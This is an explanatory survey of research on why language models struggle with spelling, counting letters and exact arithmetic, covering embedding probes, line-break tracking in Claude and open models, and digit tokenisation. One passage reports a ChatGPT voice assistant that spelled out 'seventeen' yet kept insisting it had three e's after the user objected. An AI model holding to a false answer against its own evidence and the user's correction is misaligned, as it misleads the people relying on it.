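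Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves in general that if joining the tokens gives back the string, the number of times a letter occurs in the string is the sum of its counts in each token. This holds because every occurrence of the letter lies inside exactly one token, so the sum counts it once. Boman limits the claim to ASCII characters, which take one byte each, because the two bytes of a character like ü can end up in different tokens, and then neither token contains it.

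Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store a table of how many times each letter appears in each token. For Llama 2 7B, a table of 26 letters for each of 32,000 tokens would have 832,000 entries, compared with 131 million in its embedding matrix. To count the r's in a word, the model would look up the r entry for each of the word's tokens and add them.

The proposition doesn't show that any trained model has such a table, uses it when someone asks about r's, or adds correctly. Boman proposes three hypotheses to test. Accuracy should change when the same string is split into tokens in a different valid way. It should fall for longer strings and repeated letters. It should also rise when the prompt includes a correct letter-by-letter breakdown and fall when that breakdown contains errors. The paper reports no results yet.

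### Reading letters out of embeddings

The first careful studies tested whether embeddings contain spelling information, using probes like those in the detokenisation experiments. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone. When tested on 1,000 other tokens, it spelled 32.9 per cent perfectly from the embeddings of GPT-2 Medium, 31.8 per cent from those of RoBERTa-Large (a model trained to fill in blanks), and none from random vectors.

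Some of that success came from related words, since a probe trained on "dog" can guess the spelling of "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed close relatives of the test tokens from the training set, the scores fell to 16.5 and 17.7 per cent, still far above zero.

Itzhak and Levy also trained a new RoBERTa model starting from embeddings that already encoded spelling. Within 1,000 training steps it was learning almost exactly like a model that had started from random embeddings. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds character information in a different way and reports consistent gains on standard benchmarks at several model sizes, mostly on tests with no obvious connection to spelling. Itzhak and Levy may have found no benefit because they set only the starting values, which training could then overwrite.

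Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested only whether a letter occurs in a token. They trained one classifier per letter, on equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored highest at 93.7, where chance is about 50 and 100 is perfect. That figure is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue from a graph in the earlier paper that it applies only to the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's results by letter fit this reading, as rare letters such as q and z scored above 93 but the vowels a, e, o and u scored only 83 to 86.

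Sato and Sasano measured 88.0 per cent accuracy for GPT-J across the alphabet. A probe can raise its accuracy by guessing that long tokens contain the letter, and when they matched the lengths of tokens with and without it, accuracy fell to 84.0 per cent. GPT-2 reached 75.5 per cent on the matched test. So embeddings contain information about which letters occur, with more of it in larger models. But a probe of this kind gives the same answer for "raw" and "berry" when the letter is r, so its score doesn't measure whether the embedding distinguishes one r from two.

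### How ordinary text gives spelling away

Some training text spells words out directly. Web pages include word games, spelling lists and strings such as "t h e", in which each letter becomes its own token. Typos help too, because a misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens while the words around it stay the same. Even correctly spelt words break up in several ways, as in these splits by GPT's tokeniser, which Kaushal and Mahowald list:

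| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" | d · ictionary |
| " dictionary" (with a space) | one token |
| "dictionaries" | d · iction · aries |
| " dictionaries" (with a space) | " diction" · aries |
| "dicionary" (a typo) | d · icion · ary |

These five strings use eight different tokens for one word and its plural. A model predicts better if it treats the strings alike. It could learn each correspondence separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like "dictionary", with its variants and misspellings, is split in over 200 different ways in a large sample of text. Learning the letters would cover all of these splits, as well as any that never occurred in training.

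They tested this idea on simple word embeddings, which take much less computation to train than a transformer. The letter probes scored 63.2 with GPT-J's normal tokeniser. The score rose to 66.0 when 5 per cent of words were given a random alternative split, but fell to 62.3 at 50 per cent, probably because each token then occurred too rarely in their small corpus. The effect is small, and they did not repeat the test on a full language model.

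Grammar provides other clues. About 12 per cent of English words contain a y, but 85 per cent of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can guess that they contain a y. Probes that received only grammatical information scored at most 61, so grammar explains only part of what the embeddings contain.

Sato and Sasano looked for further clues by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on altered text. In one experiment they replaced every letter at random, which removed all regularity from the spelling. They expected the probe to score 50 per cent, but it scored 58.2 because the order of the tokeniser's merges still provided a clue. For example, " abcd" splits into " a" and "bcd" if b+c comes before c+d in that order, but into " ab" and "cd" if c+d comes first. Which tokens appear side by side therefore depends on the letters inside them, and a model can pick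 this up as it learns to predict the next token. When Sato and Sasano swapped the tokens for random ones of the same length, accuracy dropped to 50.1 per cent.

Sato and Sasano trained a model with a tokeniser that cuts every word into groups of three letters, as in ent·erp·ris·e. The probe was right 80.3 per cent of the time for tokens inside a word, because English spelling limits which letters can follow the ones before the token. For tokens that begin a word, it was right 50.1 per cent of the time, which is chance.

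These studies don't show how much of a large model's spelling knowledge comes from each source. Sato and Sasano used small models, and say they could not rule out word lists and spelling rules in the training data. Kaushal and Mahowald have some evidence against lists as the main source. Alphabetical lists should make the first letter much easier to recover than the rest, but their probe recovered 95.2 per cent of first letters and 94.5 per cent of second letters.

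### How a model spells a token out

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) later tested spelling in the model's own output. It gave four open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, three examples such as "hello : h e l l o", followed by a new token to spell. The tokens to be spelled all began a word and had at least five letters, all lower case. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of them perfectly, while Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, managed 58.9 per cent. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time and did worse on later letters.

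The embeddings could explain only part of this. In the three models other than Amber, a probe recovered the first letter from the embedding more than 80 per cent of the time, but did steadily worse on the second to fifth letters. Hiraoka and Inui then ran the probe on the hidden states after each layer. To predict the k in "token : t o", for example, it used the hidden state at the "o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped in most of the models, and then rose sharply at what they call a "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway through Llama 3. In three of the four models, attention to the original token was also strongest at this layer.

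An embedding only has to identify a token for the model to be able to spell it, because later layers can supply the letters from their own parameters, much like Boman's table. The embedding probes would miss spelling stored that way. Researchers test them on tokens left out of the probes' training, so the probes can find only patterns that hold across many tokens.

This also means the letters may be available only when the model writes them out in order. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling out a word is a learned task, and that a model that can do it may still be unable to reverse the word or insert a letter. Earlier studies found that models that spell a word correctly often fail to name the letter at a given position. *CharBench* (2025), a set of test questions about characters, accordingly treats finding a letter by position and counting how often a letter occurs as separate skills.

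### Why the skill appears late in training

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied when these skills appear. They trained small transformers, with about 10 million parameters, on 19 artificial tasks, none of which involves counting. Seven manipulate whole words, for example by reversing their order in a sentence. The other twelve require knowledge of letters, such as deleting every r from "Strawberries are red and sweet." to give "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet."

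In the main experiments, the "words" were random strings, each a single token of four, six or eight characters. The vocabulary ranged from 256 to 32,768 tokens. Because the strings had no meaning or grammar, the model could solve the letter tasks only by learning which characters each token contains.

The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for much of training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer.

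Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which studies how a network becomes connected as it gains links. Here each link joins a token to a character it contains, and training gradually adds these links. At first the links form many small clusters. Past a critical number of links, most of the clusters quickly join into one large one. On this account, the general skill appears at that point because the model can then apply a task to tokens it hasn't practised that task on.

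The theory predicts that the rise comes after a number of training steps proportional to the square root of V × K, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the number of characters per token. The square root is 181 for 8,192 tokens of four characters and 512 for 32,768 tokens of eight, so the rise should come about 2.8 times later with the larger vocabulary and longer tokens. When Cosma and colleagues divided the training steps by this square root, the rises for different vocabularies lined up. That supports the formula, but they inferred the network of links from the timing and did not observe it inside the models, so another process with the same scaling would fit equally well.

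They also argue that spelling is hard to learn because the training text contains almost no evidence about it. A word completely determines its spelling, but people rarely write about which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them. Sato and Sasano's results suggest that "almost no evidence" is an overstatement, because their models learned some spelling from merges and neighbouring letters alone. In Cosma and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia sentences, which used the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers, the ordinary model never learned the letter tasks during the run.

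Much larger models trained on far more text do learn which letters their tokens contain, as Llama 3's score shows. Vocabulary size alone doesn't seem to determine how well a model spells. Llama 3 has about four times as many tokens as Amber and spells far better, perhaps because differences in training data outweigh the delay caused by a larger vocabulary.

Cosma and colleagues also added a module with about 1 million parameters that processes each token's characters and passes the result to the main model. With this module, the letter skills appeared early in training, at about the same point for every vocabulary size and token length.

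### How Claude keeps track of line length

The third kind of knowledge, a token's length, helps a model predict line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model must track how many characters the line already has, although its input contains only tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. In one example, the width is 50 characters, the line has reached 42 and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the model should predict a line break.

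The computation starts from the embeddings, which encode the length of each token. Several attention heads in the first layer use these lengths to keep a running count of characters since the last line break. In effect, each head multiplies the number of tokens since the break by the average token length, about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Ten tokens into a line, for example, the estimate is about 40 before this correction. Each head covers a different part of the line, and the sum of their outputs gives a better count than any single head does. Heads in the second layer refine it further.

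Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a curve that winds through about six dimensions, somewhat like a spring. The model therefore doesn't store the count as a single number that grows along the line of text. They call the curve a manifold, the mathematical term for a smooth shape. Its winding keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length, whereas on a straight line the 150 counts would either crowd together or need vectors of very different lengths.

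The curve also makes it easy to compare the current character count with the line width. At each line break, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, also on a curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the line is nearly full, the two vectors match and the head attends strongly to the earlier line break. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

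Late in the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the hidden states. Erasing the dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the count with the average vector for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

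Gurnee and colleagues also made what they call visual illusions. Some of the counting heads have a second role in records of code changes, where "@@" marks a point from which counting may start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended partly to it instead of the last line break, and the model predicted line breaks less accurately. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mostly ones common in code such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction badly.

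Like Boman's letter count, the line count adds up a value for each token, but the value is the token's length instead of its number of r's. So at least one trained model does learn to add up a property of tokens that isn't explicit in its input. Training encourages this because text with fixed line widths is common and every line break in it gives the model feedback. The count is approximate, and after the early layers, probes could read it with a typical error of about five characters. An error that size matters little for most line breaks but would make a count of the r's in "strawberry" useless.

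### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters. It measured how often a model predicted a line break where one belonged, and how well a probe could estimate the current count from the hidden states. The probe's score, R², is 1 if its estimates are perfect and about 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

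| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe score | Layer of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |

Most of the models had the count, usually on a similar curve, but somewhat deeper in the network than in Claude. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7 per cent of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8 per cent, so size alone does not explain the differences. T-Tech attributes them to how much line-wrapped text each family had in training, which is plausible, though the families differ in other ways too. Having the count is not enough to predict the breaks well, since the two Pythia models have almost the same probe scores but the larger one predicts far more of the breaks.

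In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the count, which a probe score can't show. They found a spring-like curve at layer 5. Removing the three dimensions that contain it made the model's line breaks much worse, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. For line widths up to 300 characters, the unmodified model's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average.

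Todd and colleagues then trained the model only to bring this curve closer to an ideal spring shape, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying just the improved curve into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the gain must have come from changes the training made elsewhere in the network.

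## Why do models miscount letters, and is tokenisation to blame?

By August 2024, people were testing chatbots by asking how many r's are in "strawberry", and many chatbots answered two. The popular explanation was tokenisation, since the model receives something like st·raw·berry instead of ten letters. Later experiments support that explanation for questions about a letter's position in a word, but the evidence is weaker for counting how often a letter occurs, as in the strawberry question.

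### From "strawberry" to "seventeen"

Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected early examples of miscounting. The author John Scalzi described a chatbot that disputed that the word had three r's, conceded after some argument, and then answered wrongly again when asked the same question in the same conversation. Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026) reports that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. The rate varied a lot between models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of mid-2024, counted correctly 82 per cent of the time in one large test and 89 per cent in another.

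Some products still failed in 2026. In May, users noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, found two p's in "Google". The reporter for PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* got the same answer in the Chrome browser, where it later disappeared, and in Firefox, where it remained. When he asked about r's in "enigmatic", the summary answered that there was one, then spelled the word correctly, with no r in it. Google told the news site TechCrunch, which covered the errors in *Why Google's AI can't spell Google (or anything else)* (2026), that letter counting was a known problem for language models and that it was working on a fix. In June, Yank-Jacobs reported that ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week. (There are three, in Monday, Wednesday and Sunday.)

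In the most discussed case, from September, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange, which Husk posted as a video. The assistant answered three and said that it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. It then spelled the word correctly, s-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n, but repeated that there were three e's. Husk objected several times that it had just spelled out four. Eventually the assistant replied "Alright" and fell silent, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered that there were still three.

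An OpenAI employee then told Husk that GPT-6 had not produced these answers. ChatGPT Voice ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the video. Husk asked why it would not do this when a user tells it to check its answer, and the employee called this a "good point".

GPT-Live was "older" only in a relative sense, since OpenAI had launched it in July (Sweezy, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*). Three days before Husk posted the video, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* listed delegation among the model's abilities. The video shows that a product only two months old could get a very easy count wrong, but it is not evidence about GPT-6.

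These are single exchanges, so they don't show how often each product fails, and none shows a leading model miscounting after working through the letters before answering. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found that GPT-4o got close to 100 per cent of such questions right when it reasoned in writing first. The errors that remain in late 2026 therefore seem to occur mainly in quick answers, and a user often can't tell which model or mode produced the answer.

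### What could go wrong

Models may miscount letters because they have to recover a token's letters from their parameters and sometimes fail. This could be called the hidden-letters explanation. It is a weaker version of the usual explanation, which PC Gamer quotes from the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial, that a model has one encoding for the word "the" but doesn't know about its letters. The stronger version is wrong, since models can spell most of their tokens.

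Even a model that knows the letters in each token has to add up the counts across a word's tokens. It might be bad at adding or at keeping track of the total, or it might have the right total in its hidden states but output a different number.

These explanations make different predictions. If tokenisation hides the letters, a model should do better when it gets them one by one, and worse on tokens that hide more of them. If the model can't count, separate letters shouldn't help. If it has the right total but doesn't use it, a probe should find that total even when the answer is wrong.

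Another reason Yank-Jacobs doubts the tokenisation account is that "strawberry" is a common word, so a model must be familiar with its tokens however they are split. That is a fair objection to the idea that rare tokens cause the errors. But being familiar with a token means knowing which words tend to occur around it, and a model could train on thousands of strawberry recipes without learning that "berry" has two r's.

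### Finding a letter and counting it

*CharBench* is the largest of these tests, with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters sampled from a general collection of text. It covers two kinds of counting question and two kinds of position question, with positions numbered from 0. It tests seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B.

| Question | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
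|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | e in "cheese": 2 | 44% | 65% |
| Where does it last occur? | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32% | 63% |

The famous strawberry question is the easiest of the four types. Larger models don't always do better on it, since Mistral 7B scored 72 per cent at counting letters, compared with 62 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

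*CharBench* then correlates each model's accuracy with properties of the string and its tokens. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. When GPT-4o was asked for a letter's position, its accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter. The correlation was −0.25 for the letter's first occurrence and −0.26 for its last, so the model tended to do worse when the letter was in a longer token.

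The word "strawberry" shows why this might happen. Its last r is at position 9. With the split st·raw·berry, a model can find that position by adding the lengths of "st" and "raw" (2 + 3 = 5) to the position of the last r within "berry" (4). The line-break experiments showed that token lengths are easy for models to learn. The position within "berry" is harder, because it depends on the order of the letters, and a longer token has more positions to confuse. Hidden letters are a good explanation for errors of this kind but not a complete one, because a correlation of −0.25 means that token length accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy.

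The number of tokens had almost no correlation with whether GPT-4o counted a letter correctly (0.01), and the average over all seven models was −0.05. How often the letter occurred in the word mattered more, with a correlation of −0.34 for GPT-4o and −0.31 on average. The four s's in "mississippi" are harder to count than its one m, and when models miscounted, they tended to give too low a number.

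On letter counts, there was also little overlap between the questions that any two models got wrong. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B use the same tokeniser, so if certain splits made certain words hard to count, these two models should have failed on many of the same words. On the last-position questions, the errors overlapped for most pairs of models, though GPT-4o was an exception.

Counting the different letters in a word seems to be a third kind of problem. Accuracy tended to fall as words got longer, and this was the strongest average correlation (−0.38). Accuracy was also higher when most of the letters were different (a correlation of 0.46 for GPT-4o), possibly because models sometimes give the word's length as their answer. That is right for "planet", where no letter repeats, but wrong for "balloon". *CharBench* doesn't test this explanation.

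These correlations cannot show what causes the errors. Every model received every string as tokens, so the correlations compare only different ways of splitting text into tokens, not tokens with individual letters. If tokenisation made the letters in every word equally hard to count, it would be to blame for every error, but the correlation with the number of tokens would still be zero.

The properties are also correlated with each other, since long tokens tend to occur in long words, where a letter can also be further from the start. Guessing can produce correlations too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B did better on the last occurrence of a letter when it was near the end of the word (correlations of 0.47 and 0.43), as would happen if they often guessed a late position. Similarly, a model that always guesses a low count will seem to have trouble with high ones. The seven models all date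 from 2023 and 2024, so the scores in the table are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Giving the model separate letters

A more direct test is to change what the model receives. Xu and Ma did this for three common explanations of the failure, using 500 English words and nine models (GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters). They asked the models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether a string of letters is part of the word, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has.

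To test whether tokenisation was the cause, Xu and Ma made the tokeniser split the word into single letters while treating the rest of the question normally. They also tried to get the same effect by changing the text, for instance by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters or by shuffling them. They reasoned that if tokenisation were the cause, accuracy should rise noticeably. It stayed about the same or fell, and no change to the text helped all the models. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenisation is not to blame.

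The result counts against the simplest version of the hidden-letters explanation, because these models received each letter as a separate token and still didn't count better. But it doesn't show that tokenisation plays no part. The models had learned from ordinary text, where words are rarely split into single letters, and Yang and colleagues found that models given single characters rebuild the original words in their early layers. A model that turns s·t·r·a·w·b·e·r·r·y back into "strawberry" may then be no better off than if it had received the usual tokens. *CharBench* also criticises such experiments because added dashes and spaces lengthen the input and make it unlike the training text.

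Xu and Ma next tested the idea that models have had too little training on individual characters. They took tasks that models do well, judging whether a film review is positive or which emotion a message expresses, and spelled the text out in single characters. Accuracy dropped only slightly and stayed well above chance, which they take as evidence that models can reason about characters. But a model could get the same result by rebuilding the words first, without using their spelling for anything else. So the test shows that models can read spelled-out text, which is a different skill from counting letters.

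The remaining idea came from Yehudai and colleagues, who argued mathematically that the size of a transformer's embeddings limits how well it can count, and that more different letters make counting harder. Xu and Ma varied the number of different letters while keeping word length fixed, then varied word length while keeping the number of different letters fixed. The number of different letters made no clear difference to GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B, but accuracy fell as words grew beyond ten letters. This is good evidence that variety of letters doesn't cause the usual mistakes. It hardly tests the mathematical limit, since an English word has at most 26 different letters and these models' embeddings have thousands of numbers.

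Xu and Ma's data contain another clue, which they don't discuss. They picked the letter to count at random from the word, so the right answer was always at least one. It averaged 1.22, so it must have been one for at least 78 per cent of the questions. The eight open models scored between 27 and 61 per cent, so all of them would have done better by answering "one" every time. Many of their errors must have been counts that were too high, as when Llama 3 found two a's in "confusable". These errors are hard to blame on a difficulty with large totals, because most of the right answers were one.

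The wording of the question also changed the scores. When Xu and Ma asked for the same letter counts in six different ways, Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22 to 55 per cent and GPT-4o's from 82 to 93 per cent. They stress that no wording helped consistently. But a letter count shouldn't depend on the wording, so Llama 3's 33-point range suggests that its answers came less from the letters in the word than from which number tends to follow such a question.

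Versions of the open models with extra training in mathematics or programming counted no better than the general versions. The programming models solved the tasks when asked to write a Python program, which Xu and Ma then ran, but failed when asked the question directly. Every method that made models reason in writing before answering raised accuracy. When Llama 3 worked through "confusable" step by step, for instance, it listed the letters, found one a and answered correctly.

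Xu and Ma also trained Llama 3 on 10,000 worked examples of letter counts, which raised its accuracy on that task from 35 to 70 per cent but lowered its accuracy on counting different letters from 58 to 35 per cent. So the model had not learned a general ability to count characters, even though each example spelled out the reasoning.

### A count that does not reach the answer

Experiments on inputs and outputs can't show whether a model has the right count internally. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), Datta, Marreddy and colleagues looked for the count in the hidden states of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as its answer, so the model had one forward pass and couldn't write out steps. The right answers to the 10,000 sentences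 were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would score 33 per cent.

All the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time, while Llama spread its answers evenly over the possible numbers whatever the word was. Versions trained to follow instructions did only slightly better, at around 40 per cent, and most of them switched between "1" and "2". The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

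The balanced test exposes these habits. A model that always answers "1" scores 33 per cent on it, but would have scored at least 78 per cent on Xu and Ma's questions. Much of the apparent difference between models in tests of this kind may therefore come from which number they favour and how often that number is right.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear probes, one for each letter and layer, to predict from the hidden states how many times the letter occurs in a word. The training data contained equal numbers of words for each count, and none of the test words appeared in it. Unlike the earlier probes for single letters, these had to distinguish one r from two.

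In Qwen2.5 3B, the probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time for single tokens in the early layers. Their accuracy stayed above 80 per cent at the last token of a word, where the model has to combine counts from several tokens. It fell below 80 per cent in every layer at the end of the sentence, where the model has to predict the number. The probes worked whether or not the model's answer was right.

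This is strong evidence against the hidden-letters explanation for counting in these models, because they hold most of the information about the letters. It also suggests that the models can combine counts across tokens. But it doesn't show, as Datta and colleagues claim it does, that a model ever had the right answer ready. Each probe deals with only one letter. To answer the question, the model must pick out the count for the letter named in the sentence and carry it to the end of the sentence. If that step failed, the answer would be wrong even though the probes were accurate.

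To find where in the model the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the hidden state from a middle layer by the output matrix to get the probabilities the model would assign to each next token if it stopped there. They tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap grew mostly in the last two layers. The feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points on average, the attention heads of the last layer added 9, and the last feed-forward block added 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

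Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the right answer, which may be too strong a term. They measured the gap on about 100 sentences that each model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The measurement does show that it moves ahead late. But a last layer that raised the probability of "1" for every word would produce the same curve without responding to the right count. In that case a default answer would outweigh a weak signal, which fits the habits of Qwen and Gemma at least as well as suppression does.

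Activation patching gives some more direct evidence. Datta and colleagues paired a sentence for which the model favoured the right number with one that had a different word or letter, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. Most of the attention heads that helped had only small effects, scattered over many layers, so there seems to be no dedicated mechanism for carrying the count. Copying in the output of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5 3B made the right number less likely, by 10 to 15 per cent on their scale, so at least one late component seems to work against the right answer. The paper doesn't report the decisive test, which would be to switch off the late components and see whether accuracy rises.

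Datta and colleagues also found lower accuracy for words that the tokeniser splits into more tokens, which seems to conflict with *CharBench*, where the number of tokens hardly mattered. The habit of answering "1", rather than tokenisation, may explain their result. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, and longer words more often contain a letter two or three times, so a model that nearly always answers "1" will do worse on them.

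They conclude that the problem is structural, since neither size nor further training removed it. But their data only cover models up to 9 billion parameters, and they say they can't tell whether much larger models behave the same way. GPT-4o's 89 per cent on *CharBench* suggests that some larger models do better, although *CharBench* used different questions and its right answers may not have been evenly spread.

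### Letters that are not there, and spelling that comes too late

These studies mostly leave out questions about letters that a word doesn't contain, such as the p's in "Google". Xu and Ma always asked for a letter that the word contains, and the right answers in Datta and colleagues' sentences were always 1, 2 or 3. Their probes included words without the letter, so the small models probably have some information that a letter is absent. But a question such as "How many p's are in Google?" seems to imply that there are some, and a model that defaulted to "one" or "two" would always get such questions wrong. It is unknown whether Google's summary went wrong in this way.

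Xu and Ma asked models whether a string was part of a given word, which is the closest thing to a test of absent letters. Half of the strings were not in the word, so guessing scores 50 per cent. GPT-4o was right 87 per cent of the time, and the open models between 50 and 73 per cent. Llama 3 answered that "Elvp" is part of "Elvis". When it wrote out the letters first, it identified the mismatch at the fourth letter and answered correctly.

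In the "enigmatic" and "seventeen" cases, the models spelled the word only after they had answered, which was too late to improve the answer.

The voice assistant did get more chances, but each of its later replies came after it had spelled out all four e's, so hidden letters can't explain those errors. GPT-Live-1 may have failed to count letters it had already spelled out, much like the models that received separate letters in Xu and Ma's experiment. Or its earlier answers may have influenced it more than the letters did, because the conversation already contained several statements that the number was three, which made another "three" likely. Starting a new conversation with the spelled-out letters and then asking for the count would help to separate these two possibilities.

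## Why is exact arithmetic hard for a system that runs on numbers?

A language model can fail to multiply 17 by 24 even though it multiplies billions of numbers to produce a single token. Those numbers are its own parameters and hidden states, whereas the "17" in a prompt is text. In Llama 3 8B, "17" is one token. Its ID is only a label, and its embedding need not contain the number 17. The chip that runs the model could multiply 17 by 24 in one step, but nothing in the network passes it those two numbers.

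A model has to learn what "17" stands for the way it learns spelling, from text that people wrote for other reasons. Training raises the probability of "22" after "17 + 5 =" without giving the model a rule for adding, so the model ends up with whatever procedure improved such predictions. This works well for most language, where a nearly right continuation, such as "couch" instead of "sofa", is usually good enough, but a single wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication wrong.

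### How tokenisers split numbers

Plain BPE treats digits like letters and merges whichever sequences are frequent. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) examines the effect in GPT-3, where a number like 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Two numbers of the same length could therefore split in different places, and the model had to learn addition for all of these splits.

Most developers have since replaced this with one of two fixed rules:

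| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma 3 |
| Groups of three, from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss, Llama 3 |

For closed models, outsiders have to infer how numbers are split. In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) inferred this from the token counters that the companies offer customers. The count for Claude Opus 4.1 went up by one for every three digits, and the count for Gemini 2.5 by one for every digit. Anthropic has changed its tokeniser since Opus 4.1, so newer Claude models may split numbers differently.

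Splitting numbers into groups of three digits produces fewer tokens, but the model then has to learn a separate token for each of the 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits. With single-digit tokens, it has to learn only ten. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic.

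Neither rule gives the model a digit's place value. The 8 at the start of 8302080 means eight million only because six more digits follow it. A row can use only earlier tokens, so the row for that 8 can't contain its place value, and the model has to work it out at a later token.

### Grouping from the left or from the right

People add long numbers by lining them up on the right. A tokeniser that groups from the left lines them up on the left instead, which causes trouble when the answer has more digits than the numbers being added. Here is an example from Singh and Strouse, with spaces between the tokens:

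```
grouped from the left        grouped from the right

  830 208 0                     8 , 302 , 080
+ 352 945 6                  +  3 , 529 , 456
  118 315 36                   11 , 831 , 536
```

On the right-hand side, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 80 + 456 = 536. On the left, 830 + 352 makes 1182, and a carry from the lower digits raises it to 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 goes into the next token with a 1 and a 5 from the groups further right.

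The tokenisers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits from the left. Singh and Strouse could not change the tokenisers, but they could add commas to the numbers. The tokenisers always split off commas, so the digits between them formed groups counted from the right. Singh and Strouse tested March 2023 versions of both models on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

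The alignment of the groups best explains why commas helped. Other separators, such as "#" and "$", worked about as well, so the models' familiarity with commas in large numbers is unlikely to be the reason. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces, which gave the models more tokens to compute with.

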